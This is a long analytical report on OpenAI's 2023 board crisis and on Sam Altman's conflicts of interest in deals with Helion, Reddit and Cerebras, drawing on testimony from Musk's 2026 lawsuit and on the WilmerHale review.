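Sutskever had by far the largest known stake among the four. Hemmadi reports that his vested shares, which he could keep if he left, were worth $4 billion (*Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*, 2026). The figure comes from text messages that Lightcap, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella exchanged that month. Sutskever did not give a value in his deposition, on his lawyer's instruction. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he confirmed that the stake was by then worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

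| Director | Vote on removing Altman | Known stake in OpenAI | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | For | $4 billion | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | For | None reported | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | For | None reported | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | For | None reported | Left the board |
| Greg Brockman | Not told beforehand | Nearly $30 billion by 2026 | Returned as president, without a board seat |
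| Sam Altman | Not told beforehand | Indirect only, through Y Combinator | Returned as chief executive; rejoined the board in March 2024 |

"None reported" does not prove that a director owned nothing. But nobody has produced evidence that D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner held a stake.

### The board's reasons

In a brief public statement on 17 November, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). The statement gave no examples, and employees, investors and reporters spent the weekend guessing what the board meant.

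Toner and McCauley explained their reasons more fully in video depositions, which Musk's lawyers played to the jury in 2026. Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). Part of her complaint was about candour. She testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). She said she was used to the board not being informed about things, so she saw this as more than one oversight. OpenAI could reply that it had not expected a research preview to become so popular.

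According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and reports from senior leaders. She said Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. If those doubts were justified, the directors could not reliably hold the company to its mission.

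Resistance to oversight is a somewhat different complaint from a lack of candour, because a truthful executive can still try to get rid of a director who asks awkward questions. In October 2023 Toner published a paper she had co-written on AI safety, which mentioned criticism that users could "jailbreak" OpenAI's products, or get round their safety limits. Altman asked to speak to her. She said he was worried about the paper because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI.

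Altman also discussed with Sutskever whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. Sutskever recalled that the paper praised Anthropic, and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. A chief executive may reasonably object when a director publicly criticises the company during an investigation, but the other directors also had reason to worry if Altman was trying to remove one of the few people who could vote him out. The dispute gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman removed, which makes her account of his conduct somewhat less neutral.

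Altman rejected the central accusation, telling the jury that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification for it (Quartz, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put it to him that people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

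### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The statement of 17 November did not mention undisclosed financial interests. That complaint became public later and mostly concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI launched in 2021 to invest money from Microsoft and other outside investors in young AI companies. In such a fund, limited partners put up the money, and a general partner chooses the investments and normally takes a share of the profits. Altman, not OpenAI, owned the fund's general partner until he gave up control in March 2024.

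In a podcast interview in May 2024, former board member Helen Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman told the jury in 2026 that he had held the position temporarily and never received money from the fund. According to Lopatto (2026), he said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else had held the position. He added that he recuses himself from related-party transactions.

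Nobody seems to have shown that Altman made money from the fund. But his explanation that he took none does not answer Toner's complaint, which was that he had failed to tell the board he owned it. A general partner who takes no profits still decides which start-ups get money, and may benefit elsewhere from favours done for founders and investors. It is debatable whether this amounted to a material interest, but the other directors could consider the question only if they knew who owned the fund.

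The 2019 limit on directors' stakes did not cover the fund. Altman met that limit because he held no equity, which he said was also why he ended up owning the fund.

It's hard to say how much the fund contributed to the dismissal. Toner cited it as an example of poor candour, and the directors may have seen it that way in 2023. The trial testimony about their reasons focuses much more on lying and resistance to oversight.

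### The safety reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

Some of the directors' examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. Toner thought its procedures became "less slapdash" during her time as a director, but she still worried about its "fragility" when she gave her deposition.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Toner learned that Microsoft had released a version of the model without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. She was concerned that the directors "did not know about it beforehand". Because the release was Microsoft's, it isn't by itself evidence that Altman broke a rule, but it supports her complaint that the directors were badly informed about safety. Her reported testimony doesn't establish what Altman knew about the release or when.

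The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version that OpenAI released in November 2023, concerns Altman more directly. Toner testified that the model came out without a Deployment Safety Board review and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. Murati testified that he had told her the same thing and had attributed the decision to OpenAI's legal team. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth.

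Murati's evidence also casts doubt on Toner's claim that there had been no review. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, gave Murati a different account from Altman's, and she put the model through the Deployment Safety Board anyway. If so, Toner was wrong, or perhaps the review took place too late for her to know about it. The accusation that Altman misled people could still be true, because it depends on what he said and not on what Murati did afterwards.

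Sutskever's memo included the same episode, but he had heard about it from Murati and never asked Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. So the claim that Altman misrepresented the lawyers' view rests mainly on Murati's account, though Toner has firsthand knowledge of what Altman told the directors.

Murati had good access to the facts, but she is not an ideal witness either. She supplied material for the dismissal, then supported Altman's return, and now runs a rival AI company. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, found that her documents "mostly confuse her own story".

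Altman denied misleading anyone in the company. He may have misunderstood the legal advice, or thought that an update to an existing model did not need another full review. Musk's lawyers asked Schizer, their expert on nonprofits, to assume the worse version, in which Altman skipped the review and falsely said that none was required. Schizer thought that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. His view of a board's duty is reasonable, but it is not evidence of what Altman did, because he was asked to assume those facts.

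### Why the board gave way

With Altman and Brockman off the board, nobody could overrule the four remaining directors. The nonprofit had no shareholders to vote them out, and Microsoft had no seat on its board. An ordinary majority was three, so even after Sutskever changed his mind about removing Altman, at least two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had to agree before Altman could return.

Employees put the most pressure on the directors. Brockman resigned in protest on the day Altman was dismissed. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board brought back Altman and Brockman. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that the two men were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup". The directors had published almost no examples of the conduct behind the dismissal, which might have answered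 this claim.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Many held equity in OpenAI that would be worth little if most of their colleagues left. According to press reports at the time, the company was also preparing a sale of employees' shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees who had expected cash soon had an unusually strong reason to want him back. They had other reasons to sign too, so the financial incentive does not prove that money was their motive. Many admired Altman, most had heard no good reason for his removal, and it was hard to refuse when nearly everyone else had signed.

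Microsoft then made the threat much easier to carry out. Nadella offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to come. Employees no longer had to choose between a damaged OpenAI and unemployment, because they could keep working with the same colleagues at Microsoft. The offer led Lightcap, Altman and Nadella to discuss OpenAI's finances by text, and Sutskever's stake later became public through those texts. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which Altman published with Taylor when he returned, he thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the main plan had failed.

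Investors could not vote either, but they could refuse to put more money into a company that needed a great deal of it. Calcalist writes that they "revolted" within days. There is much less public evidence of what individual investors threatened than of the employees' letter and Microsoft's offer.

The directors' duty was to the mission, not to the company's survival. OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe and beneficial might have to shut down a business that was doing the opposite. Sutskever agreed that this was possible in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but did not think OpenAI was in them.

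Toner's argument also had a practical difficulty, because letting OpenAI collapse would not have stopped its researchers from building powerful AI. Most of them had threatened to move to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say over their work. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore have found the threat as persuasive as a director with shares would.

Over the weekend, the directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he was very unhappy about the idea. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's links, through Open Philanthropy, to Anthropic's founders. Those links might explain why she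 was open to a merger, but they are not evidence that she had a financial interest in one.

By then the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, and Shear helped negotiate a settlement. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. The departing directors secured an independent review of what had happened and a condition that Altman and Brockman return without their board seats.

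### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review as a special committee. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. The firm looked at the management and governance issues people had raised with the old board, and at others it found itself.

In March 2024, OpenAI published the committee's summary of WilmerHale's review. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to his dismissal, and that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that the directors had thought removing Altman would reduce the company's internal management problems and had not expected to destabilise it. However, it found that they had acted on a shortened timetable,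 without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is weaker than it may sound, because a board can usually dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it. WilmerHale did not say that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman, and the summary does not say whether he lied to them.

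According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. Toner's and McCauley's testimony suggests reading this more narrowly than some people do when they cite it as proof that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. The two directors may not have thought that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, but they did think they could not rely on Altman's account of how OpenAI had checked it, which affected their ability to oversee safety.

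Outsiders can't test these findings, because OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. The summary doesn't describe any of Altman's disputed statements or mention the Startup Fund. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. Toner and McCauley were less satisfied, and said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

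The committee was also in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have undone that settlement. Altman had publicly thanked both men for doing "an incredible amount to support the mission" during the crisis. Neither fact proves bias, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. Publishing more of WilmerHale's evidence would have made it easier to judge whether the committee's position had influenced its conclusions.

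### The new board and its conflict policy

OpenAI announced the result of the review along with Altman's return to the board and the appointment of three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven members, and Altman was the only one who worked for OpenAI.

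The new directors had much more experience of running large organisations than those who had left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Her concern was reasonable, although the rushed dismissal had shown the harm that too little board experience can do.

OpenAI also said that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline might have helped executives who, like Sutskever, were afraid to raise complaints openly. The board also added new committees, including one on mission and strategy. The announcement did not describe the conflict policy or the changes to it. This left unclear, for example, whether a director must disclose control of a fund from which he takes no profits, or must leave the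 room when colleagues discuss a company he partly owns.

### Whether directors without stakes acted differently

The events of November 2023 might seem to support OpenAI's original idea that directors with no money at stake would put the mission first. All three independent directors, none of whom had a known stake in the company, voted to remove a chief executive who was making it very valuable. Sutskever, who had $4 billion at stake, also voted to remove him but changed sides within days.

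His first vote doesn't fit this explanation well. He had more to lose than any of the other three, yet he wrote the memo and wanted Altman fired. He may not have expected his shares to suffer, since he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. If so, we can infer little from the vote about whether he was willing to lose money, because he did not see it as a choice between his shares and the mission.

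Sutskever's reversal can also be read in several ways. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) recounts that he publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman. He said at the trial that he had believed "the company would be destroyed" otherwise. In his deposition, he said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been concerned about losing his equity. He still had a large stake in OpenAI then and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so his denial deserves some caution. But he had also co-founded OpenAI, worked there every day and badly wanted to avoid a merger with Anthropic, so he might well have done the same without any shares.

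Murati was an executive but not a director. She too had helped build the case against Altman but came to support his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Her case suggests that working inside OpenAI may have mattered more than sitting on its board, although it does not separate the effect of working there from that of owning shares.

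D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner differed from Sutskever in other ways. They had no jobs at OpenAI to lose and did not face its employees every day. Toner had recently clashed with Altman, and D'Angelo ran a company that both bought from OpenAI and competed with it. All three also relied on Sutskever and Murati for some of their evidence, so the four directors' votes were not independent of one another. Although the three had no known shares in OpenAI to protect, they held out only a little longer than Sutskever, and at least two of them must have voted for Altman's return or allowed it through the settlement.

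Financial stakes probably affected the outcome more through the employees than through the directors. Many of the employees who threatened to leave owned equity, and the 2019 limit on directors' financial stakes did not apply to them. They had signed an agreement that put OpenAI's charter first, but they were still free to quit after losing confidence in the board.

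## OpenAI's deals with companies its leaders partly own

When Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, his only stake in it was still a small indirect interest through Y Combinator. Most of his wealth was in other companies, and some of them did business with OpenAI. On 12 May 2026 Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lead trial lawyer, showed the court a list of nine such companies, with the value of Altman's holdings at the end of 2025. The total was more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

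Altman's largest stake in the nine companies was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. He also had $633 million in Stripe, a financial software company, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. The other six were the chipmaker Cerebras, the staff-management software firm Lattice, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio, a company called Software Applications, and the discussion site Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by the end of 2025.

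Some overlap was probably unavoidable, because Altman reportedly holds stakes in more than 400 companies (Business Standard, 2025) and OpenAI deals with much of the technology industry. The list is also not evidence that OpenAI overpaid any of the nine companies on it.

Altman's lack of OpenAI shares makes his stakes in companies that OpenAI deals with more of a problem. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million and the money became profit for Helion. Altman owns roughly a third of Helion, so his share would be worth about $30 million more. The same overpayment would cost Greg Brockman about $3.5 million, because his stake of nearly $30 billion is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its early-2026 valuation of $850 billion. It would cost Altman almost nothing, because he went without equity to help keep OpenAI's board independent of the company.

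An owner can benefit from a rise in share value without selling. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman pledged start-up shares as security for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he used to make more investments. If a company whose shares he has pledged rises in value, he may be able to borrow more.

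### Greg Brockman's ties to Altman

Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified a week before Altman. He confirmed the size of his OpenAI stake and disclosed that he also owned part of Altman's family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. Altman gave him the share in 2017, when it was worth $10 million (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, 2026). Both men were OpenAI directors by then, and OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, with no shares to give.

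Altman mentioned the arrangement to Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office. Birchall told Musk in an email that Altman had compensated Brockman "on the side" and that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam" because of it. Musk, who was then on the board, forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks, so at least one other director knew about the arrangement. When Musk's lawyer pressed Brockman in 2026 on whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

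Some evidence suggests that Brockman was willing to challenge Altman. During the founders' argument over a for-profit company in 2017, he and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgment, and asked whether artificial general intelligence was "truly your primary motivation". The Mendocino Voice (2026) recounts that Molo produced the message to embarrass Altman, but the message also weakens Musk's argument that Altman had bought Brockman's support. It would weaken that argument more if we knew that Brockman already had the $10 million share when he wrote.

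That share is probably minor beside Brockman's $30 billion stake in OpenAI, but it is the kind of business tie that Delaware's definition of a material relationship covers, and it lets him profit when Altman's investments do well. Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, also owns shares in Helion and Cerebras directly. He was therefore a poor choice to handle a deal with either company while Altman stood aside, if OpenAI wanted someone without a stake.

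### Helion

According to GeekWire, Altman brought Helion into Y Combinator, became chairman of Helion's board in 2015 and supplied $375 million of its $500 million funding round in 2021. At the end of 2025, his Helion stake was worth about two-fifths of his total fortune, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. A stake that large is almost certainly a material interest.

OpenAI's dealings with Helion stretch over more than three years, and accounts of them often run separate events together.

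| Date | Altman's position at Helion | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Chairman and shareholder | Altman asks OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion |
| By March 2023 | Chairman and shareholder | The board considers a large energy contract; Altman and Brockman do not vote |
| 2024 | Chairman and shareholder | The companies sign a first agreement |
| March 2026 | Leaves the board, keeps his shares | The companies reach a second agreement |

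Altman testified that he raised the idea with the board in late 2022 and vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis testified about a large proposed energy contract, saying that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote, Piedmont Exedra reports. She must have meant this early proposal and not the 2024 agreement, because she left the board in March 2023. Her testimony is good evidence for Altman, because she had once been a plaintiff in Musk's suit and had little reason to make Altman look careful.

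Zilis nevertheless disliked the proposal. She found it unlike anything else the board had considered, calling it "super out of left field". She also called it a "major bet on a speculative technology", since Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale. A director might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would have considered Helion if its own chief executive had not been Helion's chairman.

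It is unclear how the 2022 proposal became the 2024 agreement. The board may have approved only the idea of a deal, or the companies may have started over. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement. The Wall Street Journal had reported his recusal in June 2024, before the trial and while the talks were still going on, according to Axios (2024).

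Altman described the 2024 agreement with Helion as giving OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in the future, and said that OpenAI had never bought or received any from the company. He knew of the second agreement, in March 2026, but said he was not familiar with its details.

That second agreement appears to be the one described by Business Today, which gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. Helion expects each of its reactors to produce about 50 megawatts, so supplying the full amount would take roughly 1,000 reactors. Helion's earlier commitments were 50 megawatts for Microsoft and a 500-megawatt plant with the steelmaker Nucor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. The OpenAI framework agreement also had many unmet conditions, including the choice of a site.

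A right to buy power from Helion could cost OpenAI very little, since Helion may never produce that power. The deal could still be worth a lot to Helion's shareholders, because investors will pay more for a company with a famous customer. Business Today reported that Helion cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. A review limited to whether OpenAI had overpaid would miss this benefit to shareholders.

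Nobody has produced a comparison of Helion with other suppliers. Bids from rival fusion companies might have been hard to judge, since no company has yet shown that fusion power is commercially viable. But OpenAI could have asked how much power the same effort would secure from gas, solar or conventional nuclear plants, and how soon. If its directors saw such a comparison, publishing it would answer much of the criticism.

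### The proposed $500 million investment

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a $1 billion funding round for Helion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. OpenAI turned down the deal, which would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion.

At a $35 billion valuation, each existing share would have been worth about 6.5 times as much. Altman's stake would have risen from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion, a paper gain of $9.3 billion. The new shares would have slightly reduced his percentage ownership. If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, his stake would have been worth about $10.7 billion.

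OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion for its $500 million. For every dollar it invested, Altman's holding would have risen in value by $18 or $19 on paper. OpenAI would not have caused the whole increase, because other investors had to supply the other half of the round and accept the price, but its commitment would probably have made them much easier to persuade. Altman might not have been able to sell his shares at that price.

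Altman took no part in the formal decision, according to the Journal. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology, and OpenAI declined to invest. This is the best evidence that OpenAI could refuse its chief executive an investment that would have made him much richer. The account comes from the Journal's reporting, not sworn testimony, but some of its main facts help Altman and some hurt him.

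Some employees stayed out of an internal channel for discussing the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. Their caution is understandable, but conflict procedures depend on people writing down their doubts while a deal is still open.

In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million, none of it from OpenAI, at a valuation of $15.5 billion including the new investment (Helion, 2026). If Altman had neither bought nor sold shares, and Helion had issued no others since the $5.4 billion valuation, his stake would have been worth about $4.7 billion. That gain of $3 billion is a third of what he would have gained under the earlier proposal. Helion raised the money after OpenAI had agreed to the 50-gigawatt framework, and there is no good way to tell how much of the valuation was due to that agreement.

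Thrive Capital, which led the round, had also led the 2023 sale of OpenAI employees' shares, and Business Today describes it as closely associated with Altman. Thrive had its own money at stake, which gave it a good reason not to overpay. But a firm that also wants access to OpenAI's shares is a less convincing judge of what Altman's other company is worth.

The Journal also reported that Altman asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and that its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally. This was probably the $425 million round of January 2025, since Helion (2025) named a SoftBank fund among the new investors. Son may have liked Helion as an investment, but he may also have wanted to please Altman during the negotiations. OpenAI could then have given SoftBank softer terms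 in return, though there is no evidence that it did. A rule about contracts between OpenAI and Helion would not have covered Altman's request, because OpenAI was not a party to SoftBank's investment in Helion.

### Reddit

Altman was much more closely involved in OpenAI's deal with Reddit. The companies agreed a content partnership in May 2024, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Altman's Reddit holdings were worth more than $600 million on the day the company went public earlier that year. At that valuation, each 1% rise in Reddit's share price added about $6 million to their value.

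Molo told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room with him, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

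"Recusal" hardly describes Altman's role, because he negotiated the deal. By his account, he had a conflict of interest but worked under supervision, and other people made the final decision. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law can protect such a deal if the directors who approve it know about his part in it. His account suggests that they did, since they had asked him to negotiate.

The board had a reasonable motive for asking Altman, since he knew both companies and someone without his experience might have settled the dispute on worse terms. But his Reddit shares gave him a reason to settle generously, and he had almost no OpenAI shares that could lose value if he did. Although the other people in the room could see what he offered, they could not easily tell whether he would have pushed harder against a company he didn't partly own.

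Reddit was the only seller of its archive, so OpenAI could not collect rival bids. It would have been especially useful for the directors to compare the price with what other AI developers paid for similar material, but Altman's reported testimony does not include such a comparison. An outside lawyer could also have led the talks while Altman answered background questions, which would have kept most of his knowledge available to OpenAI.

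### Cerebras

Cerebras makes very large chips that run AI models quickly. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, less than 0.1% of his estimated fortune.

The contract was far larger, though sources differ on its value. The companies did not disclose the terms when they announced it on 14 January 2026, but people familiar with the deal put it at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Molo used that figure at the trial. The better source is the prospectus for Cerebras's stock-market listing, dated 13 May 2026, which values the deal at more than $20 billion. Bloomberg and the prospectus both describe 750 megawatts of computing power, so the first estimate was probably low, unless the companies changed the price later.

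The size of Altman's conflict depends on how much the $20 billion Cerebras contract could add to his wealth. The ratio of the contract to his stake, more than 6,000 to 1, exaggerates the conflict. If the contract made Cerebras ten times as valuable, he would gain about $29 million, which is what he would gain if Helion's value rose by less than 2%. For someone with his fortune, the Cerebras holding may well not be material under Delaware's test. He should have disclosed it anyway, so that other people could decide whether it was.

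Brockman's position is harder to assess because the value of his Cerebras shares is not public. He owned them at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy Cerebras. An acquisition would have been a more direct conflict than a supply contract, because OpenAI would have had to pay him for his shares, and buyers usually pay more than the market price. OpenAI became a customer instead, and he publicly promoted the deal as a way to speed up ChatGPT. Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, also held Cerebras equity, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of OpenAI published in October 2026.

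OpenAI had its own financial interest in Cerebras's success. According to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), OpenAI could receive up to 10% of the chipmaker under the agreement, and had already earned access to about a sixth of that by agreeing to lend Cerebras $1 billion. It could receive more shares if Cerebras reached a high valuation. Weinberg estimated in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that the listing could eventually bring OpenAI more than $5 billion.

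These terms weaken the charge that the contract served insiders, because OpenAI got much of the benefit of its promise to buy. Business Today's account of the Helion agreement mentions no such shares for OpenAI. If OpenAI asked for none, Helion's existing shareholders, including Altman, kept whatever value the promise added.

Very little is known about how OpenAI approved the Cerebras contract. Altman said in general terms that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate. His statement does not show who first proposed the deal, who negotiated it, which directors voted or what other chipmakers offered. Cerebras says its chips run some models up to 15 times faster than leading graphics processors. That would be a good reason to choose Cerebras, but the directors could not judge from speed alone whether $20 billion was a fair price.

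The *OpenAI Report Card* dates the contract to about two months after OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general, and includes it in "a pattern of self-dealing". That description is stronger than the evidence supports, because the critics give the size of the contract but not of Altman's holding, and they do not show that OpenAI received bad terms. They have a better case for asking OpenAI to explain how it handled the conflict.

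### Whether Altman's recusals were enough

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, supported Altman in court, calling him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026). Taylor was in a good position to know, although his own company also works with OpenAI. His testimony and Zilis's testimony about the earlier board make it hard to argue that Altman simply hid his stake in Helion.

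According to the Journal, however, some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had been uneasy about how little they knew of his start-up investments, and felt unable to judge how he might gain from deals he was striking for OpenAI. Helen Toner made a similar complaint about the Startup Fund. These concerns are compatible with Zilis's testimony, because the board could know all about Helion and still have no list of Altman's several hundred other holdings.

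The harder objection is that Altman vouched for Helion before he recused himself. He told the court that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, he could suggest the supplier, praise it to the directors and propose a price for an investment, then leave before the vote. Even if the directors discounted his opinion of Helion, they could not consider suppliers he had never mentioned.

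Delaware law does not forbid Altman from recommending a company he partly owns, and the directors knew he was recommending Helion in 2022 because he made the case to them himself. Forbidding executives from mentioning any company they had invested in would also lose useful suggestions, since they often invest in companies they know well. A sensible compromise would let Altman suggest Helion and disclose his stake, while someone else looked for alternatives and decided whether to pursue a deal.

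OpenAI would have difficulty finding someone inside the company without a conflict of interest to evaluate a power contract with Helion, because nearly everyone who could do so ultimately works for Altman. The federal tax regulation on excess benefits would treat these employees as conflicted if it applied, but Altman owns about a third of Helion, just below the 35% threshold for treating a company as an insider. Brockman also owns Helion shares, and if he holds more than a few percent, their combined stake could exceed the threshold.

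Altman's ordinary work also makes it hard to decide how broad his recusal should be. He testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing power, and he did this work while he chaired Helion's board. Helion competes with other energy suppliers for OpenAI's future business, so his negotiations with them may affect how much power OpenAI later needs from Helion. A recusal limited to the Helion contract would still allow him to negotiate with those suppliers, while a broader one would remove him from a large part of his job.

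Altman's departure from Helion's board in March 2026 removed only one of his conflicts. He no longer owes Helion the duties of a chairman, so he no longer has to serve both sides of a negotiation. Helion said he left so that the company and OpenAI could explore future partnerships. But he kept his shares, so leaving the board did not change his financial interest in a deal.

Besides Helion, OpenAI has pursued deals with other companies tied to Altman. In the summer of 2025 he approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker, about a partnership to put data centres in space, and proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the family office, according to the Journal. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up Altman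 had helped found. He sits on its board but owns no shares, so his conflict there involves loyalty and reputation.

After Altman's return, OpenAI created an audit committee to review directors' and executives' conflicts of interest. OpenAI still has not published its conflict policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy permits what Altman did with Reddit and Helion or whether the committee made exceptions for him.

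### The congressional and state inquiries

The jury in Musk's trial found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Fortune, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether any of these deals was improper. By then, politicians had taken up the same questions.

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether executives used nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which they had an interest. The letter, which was not a subpoena, requested a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee by 22 May, along with the company's current and past conflict policies and related documents going back to 2015. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had demanded Altman's testimony, but the letter contains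 no such demand.

Comer's theory fits the proposed Helion investment fairly well, because OpenAI's money would have helped raise the value of Altman's shares. But OpenAI did not make the investment, and most of the money it could have used came from investors and customers, not donors. Comer also wrote as though the board had dismissed Altman in 2023 because of concern about his investments, but Toner and Tasha McCauley emphasized dishonesty and resistance to oversight much more. The documents Comer asked for would still be useful, since they should show what the rules required of Altman.

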